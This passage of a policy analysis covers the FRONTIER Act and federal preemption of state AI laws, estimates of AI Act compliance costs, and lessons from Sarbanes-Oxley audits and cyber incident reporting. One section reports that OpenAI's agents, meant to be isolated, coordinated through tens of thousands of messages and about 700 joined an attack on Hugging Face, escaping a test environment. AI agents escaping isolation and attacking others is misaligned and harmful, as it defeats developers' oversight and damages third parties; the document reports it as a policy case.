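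The White House had never endorsed the bill, so its opposition did not reverse an earlier agreement. Fear of fifty different state laws cannot fully explain the opposition either, because much of HB 286 resembled a California law that large developers already had to obey. The bill did not hurt Fiefia politically. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

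### The June draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it offered the states' defenders federal safety rules. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and let licensed outsiders audit them twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

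In exchange, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said these laws included California's AB 2013, which covers training data, and that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Trade groups for large technology and software companies supported the draft. Tech Times reported that the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, called its position a "hard no" and wanted to keep state laws against automated firing and workplace surveillance. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

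The unions' reading is plausible even though the draft expressly allowed states to regulate the use of AI, because the line between development and use is unclear. A state that requires an employer to test a hiring tool for bias is regulating use, but if it requires the software company to run the same test before selling the tool, a court might call that regulating development. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the provision in court.

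The split was clearest among people who wanted the federal duties. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would preempt so many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption, saying that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

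### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills. On 23 July, they and two other Republicans and two other Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which contains the safety duties. These duties increase with a company's size.

The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model by the day of release. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents by the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines as in New York, but the Act defines incidents more broadly. Theft of a model's weights would count, as would losing control of a model, even if nobody was hurt.

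Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety plan and pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the plans, whereas most existing schemes let companies decide how demanding their plans are. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million in New York.

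The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions were good enough. A company could pass the annual audit by following a weak plan, but the verifier would have to assess the plan itself. The verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the response was adequate.

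Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. A verifier who put the chance of disaster at 1 percent would expect $10 billion in harm and could approve the precautions, while one who put it at 5 percent would expect $50 billion and could not. People who disagree about AI risk can all support independent verification in principle, but the bill would require someone to choose a probability.

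Companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, so they might look for an optimistic one. To prevent this, the bill would require verifiers to be independent of the industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if it failed to notice that a model's precautions were inadequate. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised this arrangement because verifiers could compete and improve their methods. The risk of losing their licence would be verifiers' main incentive to be careful, since the bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

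A verifier could not block a release. The bill doesn't expressly require a company to carry out the recommendations either, although later regulations could. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development or use. The first order could last up to 45 days, and later ones 90 days at a time.

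This emergency power would also protect companies, because it would be the only way the government could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Anthropic had no such protection in June 2026, when the administration imposed export controls on two of its models. Under the bill, a company could demand a hearing and see the government's evidence, although officials might avoid the procedure by giving a different reason.

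### Which state laws would give way

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas listed in the table. It would preserve state laws on child safety, the use of AI, and government purchases, as well as general laws that do not target AI developers. AB 2013 would probably survive, since it is not about catastrophic risk. States would lose much of their power to write safety rules, but their attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal duties.

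The word "new" is ambiguous. If it means duties that states adopt after the federal law, the existing frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would remain in force. If it means any duty beyond the federal ones, states could no longer enforce the parts of those laws that go further. The second reading fits better because the Act bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, but a court might have to decide.

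The bill would also create a gap in incident reporting, because it would require reports only for frontier models but limit state reporting laws for any AI model. A state could not require the developer of a smaller model to report losing control of it, even though federal law would not require a report either.

Fiefia complained at a panel in Washington on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was criticising the three-year limit in the June draft. The July bill has no expiry date, so its restrictions on states would last until Congress changed them.

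The narrower clause won over at least one critic. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had criticised the June draft's preemption but supported the July bill, according to Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president had called the earlier preemption a "generational mistake", was less satisfied and titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill did not include CCIA.

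### The Hugging Face attack and the November elections

In August METR reported on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. On 20 July, three days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

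The attack probably came too late to shape much of the bill's text, but it gave the sponsors a better argument. In June Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, had warned of falling behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". In July she cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack as a loss of control.

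On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. A week later Liccardo and 106 other House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. OpenAI's statement made federal duties easier to pass but did not settle whether states could impose stricter ones. It also weakened the bill's central bargain, because Democrats had less reason to give up state powers in exchange for mandatory duties that a large developer already supported.

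The elections on 3 November weakened it further. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They also gained six governorships, which made new state AI laws more likely. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, although the question did not separate safety from electricity bills. Technology policy journalist Rebecca Kern said Democrats could now seek stronger safeguards instead of accepting the existing compromise (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026).

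On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum instead of a maximum, so states could keep more protective laws. Federal officials could also order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, including when it had ignored a verifier's advice. Politico reported that the new version would add audit and disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

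Lau and colleagues summarise a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 has to start again.

Losing Obernolte could make it harder to pass a bill even with a Democratic majority. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump, who wants Congress to preempt state laws, could still veto the bill, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

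Courts would also have to decide when a state law was "more protective". New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's 15 days, but comparing whole laws is harder. A state might require reports within 48 hours but only after someone had been injured, which would make its deadline stricter than the federal one but its definition of an incident weaker.

None of the three speakers at the December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. According to Keith, Fiefia was not confident of one, Butler did not expect a bill to become law in that time, and Schruers expected some action but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

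### Whether the patchwork is a real cost

The problem for frontier developers is smaller than the number of state bills suggests. Most bills never become law, and many that do concern other uses of AI. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and much of the same language. OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois. Chris Lehane of OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states could create a national standard by copying one another before Congress acted.

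A large developer can meet most of the three states' requirements by following the strictest version of each. It can write one safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours and hire the auditor that Illinois requires from 2028. If sending an incident report to one more state took 20 hours of legal work at $500 an hour, each report would cost $10,000. A hundred of them would cost $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties. Schruers's concern about small businesses hardly applies, because these laws exempt them from most or all duties.

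The larger cost is legal exposure, because each additional state can fine the same company and that state's courts may interpret identical wording differently. This exposure could grow if more states pass laws, but Butler was right in 2025 that there was no evidence that companies were unable to comply with the laws then in force.

Differences between states matter much more when a company cannot satisfy two laws at once. Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do so. The FRONTIER Act would leave child safety and privacy to the states, so it would not solve that problem. It would impose uniformity mainly on frontier safety, where state laws already agree most. Its ceiling would therefore benefit developers mainly by protecting them from stricter state laws in future.

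Butler proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. States would then have less reason to add their own rules, and companies could follow one standard in most places. However, companies would have to meet the strictest state's duties nationwide.

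## What compliance has been estimated to cost

CCIA, the trade group that wants one national AI law, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The European Commission estimated that its Digital Omnibus proposal on AI would save at most €433 million a year. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, estimated that New York's RAISE Act would take a developer at most 2,810 hours of work in the first year. These figures measure different things, and each depends heavily on one or two assumptions.

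### Where the €31 billion came from

In late 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues estimated its compliance costs in their *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They calculated that the duties for high-risk systems would raise the cost of an AI system by up to 17 percent for a company that did none of the required work already. They assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk.

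The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a much larger estimate the following summer. Mueller (2021) wrote in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) told readers to look up the board members of such think tanks before trusting their reports.

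*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), a reply by researchers from the original study, says Mueller probably multiplied the study's 17 percent by a high forecast of all AI investment in Europe between 2021 and 2025. That would apply the high-risk duties to every AI system, including the 90 percent or so that the Act leaves mostly unregulated. It would also assume that no company already does any of the required work, although many already test their systems for accuracy.

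Correcting only the first error reduces €31 billion to about €3.1 billion, or €620 million a year. This is close to the top of the range in the Commission's original impact assessment, which put the cost to providers of high-risk systems at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of complying with the Act much higher, at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

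### What the Omnibus was expected to save

The Commission published its calculations for the Omnibus in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure AI literacy | 222,750 companies that use AI × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay the high-risk rules until standards are ready | 34% of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
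| Move supervision of some systems to the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simplify paperwork for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| End registration of systems that companies consider harmless | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

The literacy duty accounts for between half and three quarters of the total, and the €1,000 figure is little more than a guess. The Commission surveyed companies that had signed its voluntary AI Pact and received 44 responses. About 36 percent expected the duty to cost them up to €10,000 a year. The Commission chose a much lower average because large companies were overrepresented and many firms train their staff anyway.

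The 34 percent comes from the same survey and is the extra cost that companies expected if they had to comply without standards. Twenty percent of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80 percent, 13 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent, and the rest gave no figure. The average is 34 percent if those who gave no figure count as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to about 57 percent and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million.

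The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticised the Commission for counting savings but not costs. Governments would have to pay for the training they were supposed to encourage, and companies that had prepared for August 2026 might have to adapt again. The centre also thought that if companies no longer had to register systems they considered exempt from the high-risk rules, the Act could become more expensive to enforce, and that this extra cost might outweigh the saving of €100 per company.

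The Commission made these estimates for its proposal. The final law saves less in at least two respects, because legislators kept a weaker literacy duty for companies and a shorter registration form.

### Hours and staff for frontier developers

The EU Code of Practice contains no estimate of what compliance costs. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the Code says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

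An older memo for policymakers, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), estimated the cost of complying with the rules that the European Parliament then wanted for general-purpose models. It assumed that five employees would work full-time for three months on each model. If each employee cost the company $400,000 a year, the work would cost $500,000 per model, not counting any payment to outside evaluators. The Code is more detailed than the text the memo considered, so complying with it could cost more.

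Some companies already do part of that work. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the Code's safety chapter with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and collected passages relevant to each measure. A company that already evaluates its models and publishes a safety framework has to pay only for the additional work the Code requires.

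In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several leading language models to estimate, from the bill's text, how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $500 an hour, a high rate for work that a company's own staff could partly do, the first year would cost between $535,000 and $1.4 million. The upper figure is 0.28 percent of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold.

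Rinehart had tried this method three months earlier, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*. One test used a proposed federal rule that would have required frontier developers to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies. The estimates for a company's first year were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. Trade groups, including CCIA, said the department's figure was far too low. The head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

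Rinehart called his estimates "heroic" and offered them as a check on official figures. They are weak evidence, because a language model has no data on what it costs to comply with a law that has not been enforced. The bill also changed after he tested it. The legislature removed the outside audits required in the version he described, and the final law added regular reports on internal risks.

### The $600 billion claim

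CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, set out the estimate in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). The estimate has two parts, and neither measures what companies spend on compliance.

The smaller part, $39 billion, would come from cheaper government contracts. Wagener expected the federal government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He multiplied a CCIA finding that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive by an assumed 20 percent increase in adoption under uniform rules. This gives a productivity gain of 3 percent, which he assumed contractors would pass on in lower prices.

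The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener used a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI would raise American economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035. That would be about $660 billion that year, of which the government would collect 17.3 percent in tax, or $114 billion. Adding the smaller tax gains from earlier years brings the total to $561 billion.

Wagener mistakenly credited preemption with the whole effect of AI on the economy that Penn Wharton forecast, as if AI would add nothing to growth while states kept their laws. In the same article, he made the much smaller claim that state laws would slow the adoption of AI. If state laws reduced AI's contribution by a tenth, preemption would bring in about $56 billion in tax over the decade. He called his estimate conservative because he had used the lowest of four growth forecasts, but he still credited all of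 that growth to preemption.

In another article, CCIA estimated the federal benefit at up to $269 billion over a decade, through the same two channels. The two figures differ by more than $300 billion, which shows how much the result depends on the group's assumptions.

### Fines compared with revenue

The table shows the maximum fine as a share of annual revenue, with revenue in the same currency as the fine.

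| Rule | Company with revenue of 500 million | Company with revenue of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation: $1 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| New York, later violation: $3 million | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| FRONTIER Act, 30-day violation: $30 million | 6% | 0.3% |
| EU, safety duties for the most advanced models: the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover | 3% | 3% |

The American fines are fixed sums, so they matter less as a company grows. The European maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so it rises with turnover above €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, it is €300 million, about 100 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

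In New York, the highest estimate of the first year's paperwork costs, $1.4 million, is more than the maximum fine for a first violation. That fine alone does little to encourage compliance, but a company would probably still comply because the fine for a second violation is larger and a public case would embarrass it.

### Delay, secrets and lawsuits

None of these estimates gives a separate figure for the cost of a delayed release, a disclosed secret or a document that helps a plaintiff. ITIF, the think tank that published a summary of Mueller's report, said his total did not count discouraged investors or entrepreneurs who leave Europe. Wagener listed slower product launches and higher insurance premiums among the effects of state laws but did not estimate them individually.

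Delay is the easiest of the three to estimate roughly. For a model that brings in $1 billion a year, a delay of about 12 hours costs $1.4 million in sales, as much as the top estimate for a year of RAISE Act paperwork. The 90-day review in the draft American order would have cost up to $250 million in sales for the same model. The loss in profit would be smaller, since a company spends less on computing while it has fewer customers, and some customers will buy later.

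Secrets are much harder to value. Outsiders cannot estimate what a rival would gain from a secret without knowing it, and the developer, which does know it, has a reason to exaggerate. Legal exposure is also uncertain but could be large. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was about a thousand times the highest estimate of the paperwork's cost.

The estimates mostly omit benefits. It is hard to put a value on protecting a job applicant from discrimination or preventing a cyberattack. The cost of compliance alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a rule is worthwhile.

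### Why small firms pay more for the same duty

A company that sells high-risk AI must have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The CEPS researchers estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Spending €330,000 would take 3.3 percent of annual turnover at a company with a turnover of €10 million, and 0.003 percent at one with €10 billion. A large company is also more likely to have such a system already.

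In a press release, Mueller warned that a small or medium-sized firm could pay up to €400,000, a figure that probably adds the upper set-up cost to a year's maintenance. The German MEP Axel Voss (2022) calculated that profits at an average such firm would fall by 40 percent, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit of €1 million. But the firm would pay the set-up cost only once, and in later years maintenance would take about 7 percent of that profit.

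His average firm is also unusually large. According to the Commission's working document, 94 percent of the EU's small and medium-sized companies are microenterprises. For a firm with a turnover of €1 million and the same margin, even the lower set-up cost would equal almost two years' profit. For this reason, the Act lets microenterprises use a simpler system.

Small firms may also pay more for each hour of work. Rinehart calculated that a risk assessment under California's privacy rules would cost $6,768 if a company's own staff spent 120 hours on it, but $17,760 if the company hired consultants. The American frontier laws avoid most of this problem by exempting small developers from their main duties. The EU cannot exempt small firms from its high-risk rules as easily, because a start-up's hiring software can discriminate as badly as a large company's.

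### Whether cost explains the resistance

The estimates for small suppliers of high-risk systems are large enough to explain why these firms wanted a delay. But when the Commission asked smaller firms about their problems with the AI Act, more named uncertainty about its scope and the applicable rules (30 percent) than limited resources (12 percent). Among the AI Pact companies, 75 percent complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance. Uncertainty also costs money, because a firm that does not know whether the law covers it has to pay a lawyer to find out.

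The cost of paperwork cannot explain much of the resistance from frontier developers. Suppose that five developers each spent $1.4 million on paperwork that would prevent a $100 billion disaster. An optimist who put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 would pay up to $10 million to prevent it, and so would accept the $7 million total. The optimist would reject a delay that cost one developer $250 million to prevent the same disaster, but a pessimist who put the chance at 1 in 100 would accept it. People who disagree about AI risk can thus agree to the paperwork but not the delay, which fits the companies' recorded objections to testing.

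The highest figures mostly come from groups that oppose the rules or represent companies that would have to follow them. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cited a projection that Colorado's 2024 AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. Colorado repealed the law before it took effect, so nobody can check that projection. The Commission had an interest too, since it was defending its proposal, and the CEPS researchers were defending their study.

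No one has published a comparison of any of these forecasts with what companies later spent. The EU's high-risk rules and the RAISE Act do not yet apply, and Congress has not preempted state laws. The Commission estimated the cost of the EU's literacy duty nine months after the duty began to apply, but still relied on a small survey and an assumed average.

Experience with other regulations suggests that estimates of compliance costs could be too low or too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, which examined 200 official estimates of paperwork. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Companies also spent far more on the audits required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 than officials had predicted.

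## Sarbanes-Oxley audits and cyber incident reports

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals brought down the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The House approved the final text by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. Twenty years later Congress told operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks to the government, again with little opposition to the idea. In both cases, most of the resistance came after regulators wrote the detailed rules.

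### Fewer than 200 words

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is very short and imposes two duties. The managers of a public company must assess every year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work, and publish their conclusion. The company's outside auditor must examine that assessment and report on it. Internal controls are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment cannot also record it.

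Congress left it to regulators to decide how many controls a company had to test, what evidence it had to keep, and how far an auditor could rely on the company's own tests. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, would define the managers' duty, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a regulator that the same Act created, would define the auditors' duty.

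In 2003 the SEC estimated that the managers' assessment would cost each company an average of $91,000 a year. Financial Executives International, an association of corporate finance chiefs, later surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, about 48 times as much.

The comparison exaggerates the SEC's mistake, because the SEC's average covered small companies as well as large ones and left out auditors' fees, while the companies in the survey had average revenue of about $5 billion. But auditors' fees made up about $1.3 million of the $4.36 million, and the remaining $3 million or so was still more than 30 times the SEC's estimate.

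Much of the difference came from the board's first auditing standard, issued in 2004, which required auditors to give one opinion on the managers' assessment and another on the controls. Auditors also had good reason to test more than they needed to, because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had just collapsed over its work for Enron and the new board was about to inspect the remaining firms. Companies also had to document procedures they had never written down.

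The board replaced the standard in 2007. The new one directed auditors to begin with the risks most likely to cause a serious error in the accounts and to spend less time on the rest. It dropped the separate opinion on the managers' assessment and let auditors rely more on work done by others. An SEC survey published in 2009 found that the average cost for companies with audited controls fell 19 percent after the changes, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million.

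Costs had already been falling. Financial Executives International put the average at $2.9 million for 2006, before the new standard applied, although it surveyed a different set of companies. A company has to document its controls from scratch only once, so some of the first-year cost would have disappeared under the old standard too.

### Six extensions and an exemption

Large companies had to comply from November 2004. The SEC gave companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares a later deadline, then repeatedly extended it.

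| Decision | Managers' report required for financial years ending from | Auditor's report required for financial years ending from |
|---|---|---|
| SEC rule, June 2003 | April 2005 | April 2005 |
| February 2004 | July 2005 | July 2005 |
| March 2005 | July 2006 | July 2006 |
| September 2005 | July 2007 | July 2007 |
| December 2006 | December 2007 | December 2008 |
| June 2008 | No change | December 2009 |
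| October 2009 | No change | June 2010 |
| Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | No change | Never |

Small companies had a strong case against the full audit requirement. The Government Accountability Office found that in 2004 the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. Most of the small companies had not yet paid for an audit of their internal controls, so requiring one would have widened the gap.

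When the SEC granted the last extension, its chair, Mary Schapiro, said there would be no more. Congress then made another extension unnecessary by permanently exempting small companies from the auditor's report in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law passed after the financial crisis to tighten regulation of banks. Their managers still have to assess the controls, a duty that took effect in December 2007.

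In 2012 Congress extended the exemption to many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC extended it to more companies with revenue below $100 million. Large, established companies kept both duties throughout.

Whether the exemption counts as a breakdown depends on whether Congress is treated as one party over time. Congress endorsed audited controls for every public company in 2002 and exempted small ones eight years later, after voters had elected four new Congresses. The outcome for large companies is clearer. They paid far more than officials had predicted, complained loudly, and got a cheaper standard, but they still had to have their controls audited.

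### What the audits achieved

Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared similar companies on either side of the $75 million line. Those that had to comply paid roughly twice as much in audit fees and reported their earnings more conservatively, as the law intended. But their market value fell, so investors seem to have thought the costs exceeded the benefits for small companies.

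Other research found benefits that would not appear in a company's accounts. Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues reported in 2009 that investors demanded a higher return from companies with weak controls. When an auditor's report showed that a company's controls had improved or deteriorated, its cost of equity changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. For a company with $1 billion in equity, one percentage point is worth $10 million a year, more than twice the average first-year cost in the finance chiefs' survey. But the effect applies only to companies whose controls change, and most companies had no serious weakness to fix.

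Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated what small companies gained and lost by avoiding the auditor's report in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017). The exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them failed to disclose weak controls and didn't fix them, which reduced their later earnings by an estimated $719 million. This estimate is less certain than the savings in fees because it depends on a model that predicts which companies had hidden weaknesses.

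The exemption also gave companies a reason to stay small. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that some companies near the threshold kept the value of their shares below $75 million by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders. A revenue threshold in an AI law could have a similar effect on a developer earning $490 million a year, although a fast-growing company would give up much more by staying under it.

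None of these studies settles whether Section 404 was worthwhile overall, because nobody can count the frauds that the audits deterred. But the evidence does support treating small and large companies differently.

### The 72-hour duty for cyberattacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) followed several major attacks, including the 2021 hack of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier. The Senate passed an earlier version by unanimous consent on 1 March 2022. Congress then put the text into a large spending bill, which President Biden signed on 15 March. The final votes were on the whole bill, so they are weak evidence of support for CIRCIA itself.

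An organisation covered by the law must report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, which can then warn other possible victims. New York later chose a deadline similar to the 72-hour one for AI incidents.

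Enforcement against organisations that fail to report is fairly mild under the Act. CISA can ask for the information, then issue a subpoena, then refer the case to the attorney general, who can sue to enforce the subpoena. Organisations that do report get legal protection. According to Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, regulators may not bring enforcement actions based on what a report contains, and the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

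Congress set these deadlines but mostly left CISA to decide who had to meet them. The statute defines a covered entity as one that belongs to a critical infrastructure sector and meets the definition in CISA's final rule. CISA also had to decide which incidents were serious enough to report.

### How the rule came to cover 316,244 organisations

CISA's proposal, published in April 2024, would cover any organisation in 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business. The sectors include energy and dams, but also food, finance and commercial services. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) says most companies operate in at least one of them. The proposal would also cover smaller organisations that meet criteria for their sector, as some hospitals and defence contractors do.

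An incident would count if it had any one of four effects:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise through a third party, such as a supplier

The affected system would not have to be critical itself. If an attack shut down a large food company's payroll software, the company might have to report the attack even though food production continued.

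CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organisations, which would file 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033. It estimated the cost over those 11 years at $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the federal government.

Industry's share averages about $4,400 per organisation, or $400 a year. The largest cost is reading and understanding the rule, followed by preserving records. Writing the reports comes third because most organisations would never file one. Costs would vary widely between organisations, since a company under attack would have to write its report while the same specialists were trying to restore its systems.

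CISA described the rule's benefits but gave no dollar total. It expected the reports to help other organisations detect the same attackers earlier and fix the same weaknesses. The rule's total cost averages about $245 million a year, so it would pay for itself if the reports prevented 25 attacks a year that would each have cost $10 million.

### Objections to a rule with a low average cost

CISA received about 300 comments on the proposal. According to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), the main complaints were that the rule would cover too many companies, flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, duplicate other reporting duties and collect too much sensitive information.

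The complaint about duplication is the strongest. When CISA made its proposal, more than three dozen federal reporting requirements were already in force and every state had a data breach law. About 72,000 of the covered organisations, nearly a quarter of the total, are defence contractors that already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

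CIRCIA makes an exception for organisations in this position only if the other report contains substantially similar information, is due in a substantially similar time, and goes to an agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. Fein and colleagues point out that the proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. A contractor could therefore have to report the same attack to two federal departments.

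CISA could not solve this alone, because the Act gives it no power to change other agencies' rules. It could negotiate agreements with them and promised to work with them to reduce duplication. But companies had to judge the proposal without knowing whether any agreement would help them.

The worry about minor incidents is harder to assess. CISA's estimate implied about 26,000 reports a year, or roughly 70 a day, if reporting had begun in January 2026. An agency without enough analysts could easily miss the important ones. But an attack that looks minor to one company may be part of a campaign against fifty companies, and the company cannot know this from its own systems. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, argued that "one organization's detection is another's protection", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026).

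Some companies also feared that attackers would target the reports themselves. A database describing the networks and unrepaired weaknesses of thousands of infrastructure operators would be very useful to anyone who broke into it. CISA acknowledged the concern and invited suggestions for reducing what a report must contain.

At public meetings in June 2026, many participants asked CISA to drop the size test. This would have exempted large companies that met none of the sector criteria, but not the defence contractors. CISA made no promises and repeatedly asked speakers for proposed wording, examples and objective criteria. Writing a narrower definition that would still cover an attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline is harder than saying the current definition is too broad.

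### Four and a half years without a final rule

The Act gave CISA until 4 October 2025 to finish the rule. A month before the deadline, the government moved the target to May 2026. A CISA spokesperson said many commenters had asked the agency to reduce the rule's scope and burden, according to CyberScoop's *CISA pushes final cyber incident reporting rule to May 2026* (2025). DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) gives the same explanation and says CISA was working to "streamline" the requirements.

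CISA planned the public meetings for March and April 2026 but postponed them until June because the department's funding lapsed. More than 1,200 people took part, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). By then CISA had missed the May target, and it also missed the next one, in September.

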